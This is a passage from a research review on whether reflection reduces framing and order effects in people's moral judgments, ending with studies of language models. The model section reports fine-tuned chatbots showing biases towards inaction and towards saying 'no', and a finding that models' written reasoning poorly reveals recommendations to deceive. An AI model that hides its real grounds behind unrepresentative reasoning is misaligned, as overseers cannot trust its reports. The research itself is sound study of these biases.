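If CRT puzzles do affect moral verdicts, reflection may not be the reason. The puzzles also make people work with numbers, and someone who has just been calculating may pay more attention to how many people die.

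To separate these explanations, Spears, Okan and colleagues gave 452 people in Spain either a version of the CRT or the Berlin Numeracy Test (*Can induced reflection affect moral decision-making?*). The numeracy questions, such as how often a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws, take work but have no particular wrong answer that tempts most people. About half of the participants received feedback. After a wrong answer, they learned it was wrong, got a hint and could try again. Everyone then judged three dilemmas similar to Paxton's.

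The main analysis covered the 406 people who had made at least one mistake. Feedback raised scores on both tests, but its effect on moral verdicts depended on the test (interaction p = 0.026). The model's estimates imply that feedback on the numeracy test roughly doubled the odds of a more utilitarian answer, while feedback on the CRT had almost no effect.

This result doesn't fit well with the idea that overriding a first reaction makes people utilitarian, because feedback on the CRT trains that skill but didn't change the verdicts. Attention to numbers doesn't fully explain the result either, because the CRT questions are also numerical. Spears and colleagues speculate that the tempting answers in the CRT hold people's attention and limit how much they deliberate. They also note that they didn't measure mood, which both the feedback and the difficulty of the tests could have affected.

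The interaction is not strong evidence on its own, especially since the researchers chose their final model after dropping terms that did not improve the fit. The experiment also had no group that went straight to the dilemmas, so it can't show whether taking either test changed people's verdicts. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with manipulation checks. Better scores on reasoning puzzles are otherwise good evidence that a prompt made people reflect, but here they did not guarantee any change in how people judged a moral case.

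### Thinking about reasons

Asking people to think about the reasons for their choices has a more consistent effect. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which this made people more sensitive to moral norms such as "do not lie" or "help those in need".

A standard trolley case can't show this, because someone who refuses to push the man may care strongly about the rule against killing, care little about the number of deaths, or prefer not to intervene in anything. The researchers therefore used the CNI model. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, describe it as measuring sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction or action (I).

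The model needs four versions of each dilemma. In two of them a norm forbids the action, and in the other two a norm requires it. Within each pair, the benefits of acting exceed the costs in one version and fall short of them in the other. The model then treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the person chooses whatever has the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm.
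3. If neither settles the matter, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I.

In the standard case, where a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the probability of accepting the act is therefore:

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The other versions have similar equations. They add (1 − C)N when a norm requires the act, and drop the standalone term C when the costs exceed the benefits. Fitting all four equations to people's answers gives the three values.

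The invented figures below show why all four versions are needed. They start from C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5, then change one value at a time. Each cell is the percentage of people who accept the act.

| | Forbidden, more good than harm | Forbidden, more harm than good | Required, more good than harm | Required, more harm than good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
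| More sensitive to norms (N = 0.75) | 30 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Less sensitive to consequences (C = 0.07) | 30 | 23 | 77 | 70 |
| Stronger preference for inaction (I = 0.75) | 30 | 10 | 70 | 50 |

All three changes lower acceptance in the standard case from 40% to 30%, so researchers could not tell them apart using only that case. Of the three, only greater sensitivity to norms makes people both less willing to act when a norm forbids it and more willing to act when a norm requires it, whatever the consequences.

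*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) summarises three experiments in which one group thought about reasons for their answers while another relied on intuition. The samples were 165 online workers, 249 undergraduates and another 503 people online, and everyone judged 48 dilemmas. The reasons group was more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second. Their general preference shifted towards action in the first experiment, towards inaction in the second and not at all in the third.

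The third experiment added a group who thought about their intuitions before answering. This group did not show the same rise in sensitivity to norms, so stopping to think was not enough to produce it. The rise also didn't depend on how long people took. This fits Isler and colleagues' finding that asking for reasons improved puzzle scores but a delay did not.

However, no group was left to answer in its usual way. Telling people to rely on intuition may have lowered their sensitivity to norms, in which case thinking about reasons might add little to their usual sensitivity. The researchers also didn't control which reasons people thought about. If most people find rules easier to put into words than calculations of benefit, that alone could make a request for reasons favour rules.

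Baron and Goodwin (2020) rejected the model, partly because of the dilemmas it relies on. Gawronski and colleagues replied that Baron and Goodwin had misunderstood key aspects of it. One worry is that participants may disagree with the researchers about which act a norm requires or which outcome is worse, in which case the estimates would partly measure that disagreement.

The results of Ng and colleagues and Paxton and colleagues appear to conflict. Puzzles made people more willing to break a rule for a better outcome, while thinking about reasons made them more attached to the rules. Since the puzzle effect has mostly failed to replicate, it may be that only the effect of thinking about reasons is real. Either way, reflection doesn't move verdicts in a single direction. Two researchers who prompt reflection, one with puzzles and one by asking for reasons, could get different moral judgments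 of the same case, and neither would have shown that those judgments depend less on how the case is worded.

### Four prompts and no consistent change

Kneer and colleagues compared several prompts to test the claim that careful reflection would bring ordinary people's judgments closer to those of philosophers. Their cases were about knowledge, belief and what names refer to rather than moral dilemmas, so the results apply to moral judgment only by analogy.

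Some participants answered normally, and the others received one of four prompts:

- People in the delay condition had to wait 40 to 60 seconds, and the instructions encouraged them to read slowly and think about variations of the case.
- In the payment condition, the researchers promised to double people's pay for the "right" answer. Everyone in this condition got the extra money, whatever they said.
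- People in the reasons condition learned in advance that they would have to explain their answers in detail.
- The last group solved a simple mathematical puzzle first.

Five experiments used four cases. In one, Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago, and most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is. In another, Kate has studied for an exam and gives the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death, but hesitantly. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something without believing it, yet over 80% of people who received no prompt said she knew the date. Only about 30% of those asked about belief said she believed it. In the third, a film executive adopts a profitable policy without caring how it affects the films. In the last, a man called Gödel is famous for a proof he stole, and the question is whether someone using the name refers to him or to the person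 who discovered the proof.

| Experiment | Case | People | Effect of the prompts on answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stopped clock | 179 | None detected (p = 0.36) |
| 2 | Stopped clock, with payment and reasons only | 264 | Payment moved answers away from the philosophers' view (p = 0.004) |
| 3 | Exam | 385 | None detected (p = 0.86) |
| 4 | Film executive | 701 | None detected (p = 0.85) |
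| 5 | Stolen proof | 274 | None detected (p = 0.28) |

In the first experiment, payment and giving reasons seemed to bring people's answers closer to the philosophers'. Experiment 2 tested this with more participants, and the pattern reversed. People promised extra money were more likely than the control group to say that Wanda knew the time. Kneer and colleagues conclude that the reasons prompt had the same effect, but its difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.15). They have no ready explanation for the reversal other than chance. Across their 18 comparisons between a prompt and a control group, chance alone would produce at least one p-value as low as the one for payment about 7% of the time.

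People who took longer without being asked to did not answer differently from those who answered quickly. Overall, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about their preference for analytic thinking also did not answer differently from those who scored lower.

The experiments had a good chance of detecting moderate effects but could have missed small ones. The samples may also have left little room for improvement. In the exam experiment, attention and comprehension checks removed 233 of the 618 people, so those who remained were probably careful readers already. Because the puzzle was apparently new to this kind of research, earlier studies can't show whether it makes people reflect.

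Some philosophers would say that none of these prompts produces the kind of reflection they mean. Antti Kauppinen, for example, argues that finding out what people really think about a case requires a conversation in which the questioner varies the case and draws out its implications. Kneer and colleagues accept that they didn't test this kind of reflection. They reply that philosophers' own judgments may not meet such a demanding standard, and that those who defend the standard need to explain why it matters.

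The experiment about the film executive comes closest to testing framing. Half the participants read that the policy would make the films artistically better, and half read that it would make them worse. Participants were much more willing to say that the executive knew or believed the policy would have this effect when it made the films worse, a gap of about one standard deviation. This isn't strictly a framing effect, because the two versions describe different facts. But few philosophers, if any, think that the desirability of an outcome should affect whether someone knows about it, so careful thought might be expected to narrow the gap.

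Kneer and colleagues report only that the prompts did not change people's average agreement. This does not test whether the prompts narrowed the gap between the two versions, which could happen without changing the average. If the groups were about equal in size, comparing the control group with the four prompt groups combined would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting that the gap had halved.

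## Why can careful thought leave these effects in place?

A framing or order effect can survive careful thought if people accept a moral case as it was described to them, or if they use the effort to defend an answer they have already reached. Some researchers also argue that many of these effects aren't errors, which would leave reflection little to correct. No single explanation fits all the results, and the ones that fit framing effects best explain little about order effects.

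### Reasoning inside the frame

LeBoeuf and Shafir argue that people weigh the options carefully but never restate them. If so, simply encouraging people to think should do little, but giving them the missing half of the description should reduce the effect.

An experiment by Kühberger (1995) fits this prediction. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) explain in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that the disease problem describes both outcomes of the risky programme but only one side of the sure programme, either the people saved or the people who die. When Kühberger described both sides of the sure programme ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the framing effect disappeared.

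Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked academics to consider different ways of describing each case, and this did not detectably shrink the effect. But the academics did not have to write down the alternatives, and they could follow the instruction without working out the number of deaths, so the result is only weak evidence against the explanation.

A bigger difficulty is that many people who see both descriptions don't think they have made a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that such people want to be consistent, but reported no figures. Frisch (1993) found that, among people whose answers to the disease problem changed with the wording, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the two versions should get the same answer.

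McKenzie and colleagues had participants read both wordings of a disease problem, and 71% chose the sure programme when the outcomes were described as lives saved, against 55% when they were described as deaths. They then put the two versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. People who had shown the framing effect gave an average rating of 1.3, and the others 0.1. Reading an argument for consistency and an argument against it hardly changed these ratings.

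Those figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and people may have been defending what they had just done. But if the only problem were that people don't think of the other description, more of them should have changed their minds when they saw it.

### Finding reasons for a first reaction

Another possibility is that people reach a verdict first and then reason to defend it. If so, the principles they endorse should depend on the verdict that the wording or order produced. Skilled reasoners should be better at defending their verdicts but no less affected by wording and order.

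People can be wrong about their own reasons. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, recounts a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people judged the quality of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the stockings at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left, but said they had chosen them for the knit or workmanship.

The best-known evidence on moral judgment comes from *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012). Philosophers and two comparison groups judged pairs of cases in different orders. At the end, they answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing as a means as worse than killing as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first (p = 0.02).

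The gap was larger when the researchers also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, in which the same conduct, such as drunk driving, is harmless in one case and fatal in the other. When both orders encouraged philosophers to treat the paired cases differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both encouraged equal treatment. Among philosophy PhDs who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

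In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog post about the study, Schwitzgebel (2012) concludes that philosophical skill in such cases shows up mostly in choosing principles to rationalise verdicts. One reader objected that fitting principles to verdicts about cases is a respectable way to do moral theory. Schwitzgebel's reply is a good one if the order effect is real. He said that a principle adopted this way could even be true, but that the order of the cases helped decide which principle people adopted, and they would not accept order as a reason for adopting it.

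That is uncertain because the 2015 experiment did not reproduce the earlier 16-point difference in support for the doctrine. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of seeing Switch first ran from 12 points less support to 6 points more, which excludes a difference that large. However, the 2015 experiment had no moral luck cases, put the rescue problems before the question about the doctrine, and told half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were both in the condition closest to the original and unfamiliar with the earlier research, too few to confirm or rule out a 16-point difference.

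One result in the 2015 data does look like rationalisation. Among academics outside philosophy, 60% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop (p = 0.005). In both cases a death serves as a means, so the doctrine applies equally to both. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the shove made Push seem much worse than Switch, and that people then endorsed the doctrine because it appeared to explain the difference. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction (63% against 57%), which was not significant.

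Rationalisation therefore remains a plausible explanation with thin support. None of these results shows that people who reflect more also rationalise more.

### Matching the second answer to the first

Order effects may come from a wish to be consistent. Someone who has just called it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley (Push) may notice that diverting the trolley towards one person (Switch) also trades one life for five, and judge it more harshly to match. If so, second answers should move towards first ones, and Switch does look worse after Push. If people were merely contrasting the cases, Switch should look better.

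It is harder to explain why order changes judgments of Switch about three times as much as judgments of Push. A simple wish for consistency should produce shifts of about equal size, making people more lenient about Push after they have approved of Switch and harsher about Switch after Push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that in earlier studies, order affects only acts that people normally find acceptable, and only straight after a case in which they reject the proposed act.

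That rule seems slightly too strict, since ratings of Push and Drop also became somewhat more lenient in the large 2015 sample. It may be more accurate to say that each answer influences the next, and that people hold their verdict on Push more firmly. Wright (2010) found some support for this in a study of people without philosophical training, where order was less likely to affect the judgments they were confident about.

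Another possible explanation, which Sam Rickless suggested in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, is that the order of the cases changes which feature of Switch stands out. Switch looks like redirecting an existing threat when people see it on its own, but like an action that kills someone when they see it after Push. This could happen even if people didn't care about consistency, and more thought might not help, because they would be thinking about the feature that the earlier case had made prominent.

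If people want their answers to match, reflection could even enlarge order effects by making the resemblance between two cases easier to notice. People who enjoy thinking are more likely to repeat their answer when they see both wordings of a problem. In the 2015 experiment, however, reflection made equal ratings of the trolley cases less common and left the order effect about the same. Participants apparently became better at seeing differences between the cases, which a stronger wish for consistency would not explain.

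This explanation also can't account for ordinary framing effects, because people who see only one wording of one problem have no earlier answer to match. It is more useful for explaining why people who see two wordings side by side stay close to the view they formed from the first.

### When the wording is informative

Mandel (2014) argues that people naturally take "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" to mean at least that many. If they do, a careful reader may be right to respond to the wording.

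Suppose a reader takes "at least" to allow for up to 100 more people, and expects about 50 more. If the sure programme saves "at least 200" people, the reader expects it to save about 250, which is better than the gamble's average of 200. If it lets "at least 400" people die, the reader expects about 450 deaths, which is worse than the gamble's average of 400. It would then be sensible to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, and the reader would have no reason to change either choice after thinking harder.

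Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should have the same effect wherever it appears, but in their experiment it had a large effect in the first rescue problem and almost none in the second. They add that experts, who presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, should have shown smaller effects but did not.

The point about position is a good objection to Mandel's reading as a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule it out as a partial one. People's first answers influenced their second ones, and this influence could have cancelled an effect of wording that was still there. Mandel's later work with Kapler provides stronger evidence, because a clear gap remained even with "exactly" in both wordings. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt the reading, because similar effects occur in money gambles where "at least" is an implausible interpretation.

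A speaker's choice of wording can also carry information. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reported a research team's record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the number of successes rather than failures if the team was strong. A manager who hears about 30 successes in 50 projects, rather than 20 failures, therefore has some reason to think well of the team. Similarly, a doctor who mentions an 85% survival rate may be hinting that the treatment does better than the usual one.

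This explanation works well for descriptions of a single thing, but less well for the disease problem, where both programmes get the same kind of description. To justify the usual answers, describing outcomes as lives saved would have to suggest that the sure programme is better, and describing them as deaths would have to suggest that the gamble is better. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established that the wording does this.

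Another defence of choices that change with the wording is that people may have no settled preference between the options. This differs from finding them exactly equal. If someone found two programmes exactly equal, saving one more person under the first would make it the better choice. But someone torn between saving some people for certain and a chance of saving everyone might still be torn after that improvement. If neither choice would be a mistake, letting the wording decide isn't one either, and further thought might only confirm that the person has no decisive reason to choose one over the other.

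That argument is reasonable for a choice between two rescue programmes with the same average result. It is less reassuring when people are judging whether an act is wrong, because a judgment that depends on the wording is weak evidence about the act.

### Weakening the first response

Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, suggest that even when reflection changes people's responses, it may not correct them. They call the response that comes to mind soonest the dominant one. If people don't act on it at once, it fades and others have time to emerge. Deliberating takes time, so it makes the dominant response less likely, whether or not that response was a bad one.

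Some support for the proposal comes from research with three- and four-year-olds on tasks where the tempting response is wrong. A delay of a few seconds reduced their errors, even when a distracting task kept them from using the time to think. The proposal also implies that deliberation should do harm when the first response is good. In a 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues, people who deliberated before choosing a poster for their home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than people who had not.

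Martiny-Huenger and colleagues tested the idea on framing effects in three studies with 175 people in total. Each person made 54 or 78 choices in an imaginary negotiation over land, with small payments at stake. In one trial, 20 hectares were available, and the player chose between getting 4 hectares for sure and taking a gamble with a 30% chance of 16 hectares and a 70% chance of none. Half the trials described the results as gains and half as losses. Some people memorised a plan to think carefully before deciding, some memorised one to respond quickly and spontaneously, and others had no plan.

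| Study | People | Framing gap, plan to be quick | Framing gap, no plan | Framing gap, plan to think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53 | 27 points | – | 8 points |
| 2 | 53 | – | 14 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 69 | 18 points | 12 points | 6 points |

The researchers also varied which option paid more on average, and people took some account of this. In the first study, they chose the risky option 60% of the time when it had the higher average payoff and 39% of the time when the safe one did. But planning to think carefully did not detectably make them more responsive to average payoffs. If careful thought had improved their reasoning in general, it should have helped here too.

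A small piece of algebra shows why a smaller gap need not mean better reasoning. Suppose people give the answer the wording suggests with probability d, and otherwise choose the risky option with probability r under either wording:

P(risky, losses) = d + (1 − d)r

P(risky, gains) = (1 − d)r

The difference between the two is d. Anything that makes people give the suggested answer less often will shrink the framing gap, even if they choose at random instead.

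The evidence is weaker than the agreement among the three studies might suggest. In the second study, people who planned to think took no longer than the others (8.5 seconds in both groups), so it's unclear what the plan changed. The analysis also allowed for differences in how often people gambled but not in how strongly the wording swayed them, which makes the effect of the plans look more certain than it is. Failing to detect a benefit for average payoffs also doesn't show that there was none.

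This explanation works better for choices made in 5 to 10 seconds than for longer moral judgments. The academics in the 2015 experiment typically spent more than a minute on the first rescue problem when told to reflect, and the wording still had a large effect. If the first response fades within seconds, something else must have kept the effect going.

### Do laboratory prompts elicit real reflection?

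All five explanations assume that people in these experiments reflected, which some philosophers deny. In passages that Kneer and colleagues quote, Ludwig (2007) says that a thought experiment calls for judgments based solely on competence with the relevant concepts, and that reaching them can take considerable reflection. Kauppinen (2007) distinguishes surface intuitions from robust ones, which competent and careful speakers would have in suitable conditions. He recommends finding the robust ones through conversations with people. These conversations would also separate what a sentence means from what it suggests, which would directly address the problem of a reader taking "200" to mean "at least 200".

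Kneer and colleagues distinguish thin reflection, which means attention and effort, from thicker kinds that add requirements like these. They make two replies to people who demand more:

- The thicker the definition, the less likely it is that philosophers' own judgments meet it. Many verdicts about cases don't seem to follow from the meanings of words. Two people can understand "wrong" equally well and still disagree about Push.
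- A definition can win the argument by stipulation. If a judgment counts as reflective only when nothing but conceptual competence produced it, then a judgment that responds to what the wording suggests is unreflective by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The charge of stipulation is stronger against Ludwig than against Kauppinen. Ludwig defines reflection partly by what influences the result, whereas Kauppinen's conversation is a procedure, and whether it reduces framing effects is an open question. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning some people to a conversation and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't have one, although Kauppinen thinks that holding such conversations means giving up the experimental method for the Socratic one.

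Ambardekar gives another reason to test this. The argument that psychology has discredited reflection mostly concerns people thinking alone. Reflection with others, who can disagree and ask for reasons, may do better, though Ambardekar does not claim that it does. In conversation, a questioner who varies the case also has to present the variants in some order, and could cause an order effect while trying to remove one.

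In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini questions the tests of philosophers. Most philosophers already know the trolley cases, so they should be able to report the view they reached years ago, and the order of the cases on a survey should make no difference. Order did make a difference in 2012, so some of them must not have been reporting such a view. They may not have been experts, may have answered without paying attention, or may never have formed a view. In a survey of professional philosophers, only 48% gave a plain answer to the trolley case, and the rest chose responses such as "leaning toward" one side.

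According to Rini, none of these possibilities threatens the claim that philosophers' considered judgments are reliable, which would be in doubt only if their views changed over time without their knowing it. Wright's finding about confidence suggests that people can often tell which of their judgments are unstable.

The 2015 experiment partly answers this, because philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion showed order effects no smaller than those of other philosophers. But a single question about stability is a weak test, since few professionals would like to call their opinions unstable. Rini borrows the idea of a considered judgment from John Rawls, who lists stability among its features. If researchers therefore discard every judgment that changes, the rest will be stable by definition, whatever philosophers are like. To avoid this, they would have to identify the considered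 judgments before testing for order effects, for instance by asking about confidence.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

For framing, the test would give each person one wording of a rescue problem and compare first answers. One group would answer at its own pace. Each of the others would do something different before answering:

| Before answering, people | The framing gap should shrink if |
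| --- | --- |
| Write down how many would live and how many would die under each programme | They normally reason inside the frame |
| Learn that the numbers are exact and that a coin toss chose the wording | They were responding to information in the wording |
| Spend a minute on an unrelated task | The first response simply fades |
| Write reasons for the answer they favour | Giving reasons corrects a first reaction instead of defending it |
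| Discuss the problem with a trained interviewer | Real reflection requires dialogue |

Writing down both outcomes also rules out the "at least" reading, so telling those two explanations apart requires the coin-toss group. If the gap starts at 40 points, detecting that any one of these steps halves it would take about 176 people per wording in each group, or roughly 2,100 in all. About 350 of them would need an interviewer, which may be why nobody seems to have run the study.

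For order effects, a study could make a different comparison, between people who rate Push before rating Switch and people who only read Push first. If people adjust their second answer to match their first, those who only read Push should show a smaller shift in their Switch ratings. If Push changes which features of Switch stand out, reading it should be enough to produce the shift.

To test philosophers' expertise, Rini proposes surveying the same philosophers twice, asking how confident they are, and letting them answer "no settled view". Randomizing the order of cases each time and interviewing half of the philosophers would also test Kauppinen's claim. If confident philosophers still changed their verdicts with the order after a proper interview, it would be hard to blame shallow laboratory prompts. If only the interviewed philosophers gave the same verdicts regardless of order, that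 would suggest that the prompts were too weak, and that much of the solitary thinking philosophers rely on is too weak as well.

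## Do language models become less sensitive to framing when they reason first?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can become less sensitive to framing when they reason before answering, but the effect depends largely on how they reason. In the most detailed test on moral cases, step-by-step reasoning halved a bias towards inaction, though about half of that change was a shift to the opposite bias. Two other reasoning prompts made the bias worse.

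Language models now produce many of the moral labels that developers use to train and test other models, so the stability of their answers matters in itself. Models are also easier to test than people, because a researcher can give the same model the same case with reasoning on or off. The researcher can also start a new conversation for each wording, so that the model has no earlier answer to match.

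None of this is evidence about people, because a model's "reasoning" is text it generates before its answer, and its training data almost certainly included discussions of the trolley cases. Reasoning may even push models and people in opposite directions. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models recommended honesty more often after reasoning, whereas people in earlier experiments tended to become less honest when they had time to deliberate.

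### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for inaction over action) than people did, especially in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

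Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Suppose someone is on an important call while their roommate is in trouble. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, changing the wording in this way shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model.

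Both biases probably come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. It is unsettled whether order and wording effects are larger in models than in people, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026).

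### Two versions of an injured deer

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of scenarios, and uses it to compare ways of reasoning. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one scenario the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to, and in the other the friend will kill it unless the driver objects.

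| Answer | The friend is waiting. Will you have the friend kill the deer? | The friend is about to act. Will you stop the friend? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| No | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

Consistent answers would be "yes" and then "no" in favour of a quick death for the deer, or "no" and then "yes" against killing it. Answering "no" to both questions leads to opposite outcomes for the deer, so the answers have only inaction in common. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias and count two "yes" answers as action bias.

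The two versions differ in what happens by default, which is a fact about the situation, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. Someone who thinks intervening carries a special responsibility could answer "no" to both versions without contradiction. The test also can't separate a preference for inaction from the bias towards the word "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, because inaction is always the "no" answer.

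The researchers put each version to eight models separately and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for its smaller Gemma 3 12B. Gemini answered "yes" to both versions in another 23% of pairs, so its low rate doesn't mean that the default had no effect on it.

These rates apply to unusually contested cases. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs and had a model answer each one as five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least two roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models gave two "no" answers to about 30% of the selected pairs, compared with about 17% of a random sample from the full set.

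Five further models, some of them newer, also showed the bias, at rates of 6% for GPT-4o, 12% for Grok 4.3, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% for DeepSeek Chat and 25% for GLM-4.6. The comparison of reasoning prompts covered only the original eight models, which are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Four ways to reason before answering

The four prompts asked the models to do different things before their final answer:

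- Think step by step.
- State a general moral principle in one sentence, without using "yes" or "no", and then apply it.
- Give a tentative answer, then make the strongest case for the opposite answer.
- Give a tentative answer, then imagine the same situation with the default reversed and judge that version afresh.

The table gives averages across the eight models.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome favoured both times |
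| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reversed case | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced omission bias in all eight models. On average, the share of pairs with two "no" answers fell by 16 percentage points, but the share with two "yes" answers rose by 8, so consistency improved by only 8 points. Llama 3.1 70B became less consistent even though its omission bias fell, favouring the same outcome in 75% of pairs, down from 84%.

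Stating a principle first had a similar effect on most models, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of double "no" answers from 49% to 90%. Among the other seven models, the average rate fell from 27% to about 11% with either prompt, and they were slightly more consistent when they stated a principle (76% against 74%).

Imagining the reversed case increased omission bias in all eight models, with Gemini's rate rising from 6% to 68%. This is surprising because comparing the two cases should make an inconsistency easier to notice. Arguing against a tentative answer increased the bias in six of the eight.

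Lee and colleagues suggest that a model in a hard case tends to answer "no" first and then justify that answer in its later reasoning, much as rationalisation would work in people. But both harmful prompts did more than ask for an early answer, so a better test would ask for a tentative answer followed by ordinary step-by-step reasoning. None of the prompts did this.

The content of the reasoning is a poor guide to whether it helped. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had answered "no" twice without reasoning. After step-by-step reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to two "yes" answers. The models used the language of moral principle in 61% of the cases that became consistent and 62% of those that changed to two "yes" answers.

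### Switching built-in reasoning on and off

Many recent models have a "thinking" mode that generates reasoning without a special prompt. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with this mode on and off. Turning it on changed 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model.

Ten of the scenarios came in two equivalent wordings. With or without thinking, every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine pairs, and two models were slightly less consistent with thinking on. With so few pairs and such high scores, the test could hardly have detected a benefit from thinking. Some models also did very little of it. Claude averaged 33 tokens, or perhaps two sentences.

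Madur also varied details such as a person's nationality or religion in ten other scenarios. The five models gave inconsistent verdicts in 9 of 50 sets of variants without thinking and in 5 of 50 with thinking. This difference is small and may be due to chance.

Larger differences appear in risky choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) cites a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which found that conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wordings but reasoning models were not. This is promising, but reasoning models are also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as Madur's does. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found framing effects in both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 when scenarios were described in words, so not every reasoning model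 seems to be immune. The effects disappeared only when the problem was presented as pure mathematics, and both models then called the options equivalent every time.

Results for everyday moral conflicts are less encouraging. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about what random variation between runs would produce. Retelling the same events from a different point of view altered 24%.

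Changing the instructions affected verdicts even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied, among other things, whether a model explained its verdict before or after giving it. Verdicts under different structured prompts agreed only 68% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also examined models with extended thinking and report that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable.

Reasoning might stabilise some answers without correcting any errors. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, rewording a dilemma reversed recommendations to deceive far more often than recommendations to be honest, however long the models had reasoned. They propose that reasoning gives a model more chances to move from an answer that changes easily to a more stable one. As evidence, they removed the final decision from samples of reasoning and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were about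 97% accurate when the decision was honest, but no better than chance when it was deceptive. Written reasons may therefore be a poor guide to what produced a verdict.

### Restating the problem

Like people, models may accept the frame they are given and reason from it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes requests for advice. Describing the same probability as a loss instead of a gain changed the kind of recommendation in 32% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". Restating the probabilities in a standard form cut such changes from 34% to 7% in a matched comparison. This improved consistency much more than any of the four reasoning prompts did, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

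Extra information reduces framing effects less reliably. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models choices like the disease problem, with reasoning off, and the framing gap ranged from 27 to 79 points. They then let the models read up to four of seven cards with details about the options. Some cards described the outcomes in the opposite terms. With two cards, the gap shrank in every model. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 to 36 points, but rose to 66 when it could read four.

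Even large reductions in the framing gap are hard to interpret. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, and the model chose the safe option 100% of the time under one wording and 96% under the other. But most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they may have made the safe option so attractive that the wording had little effect on the choice.

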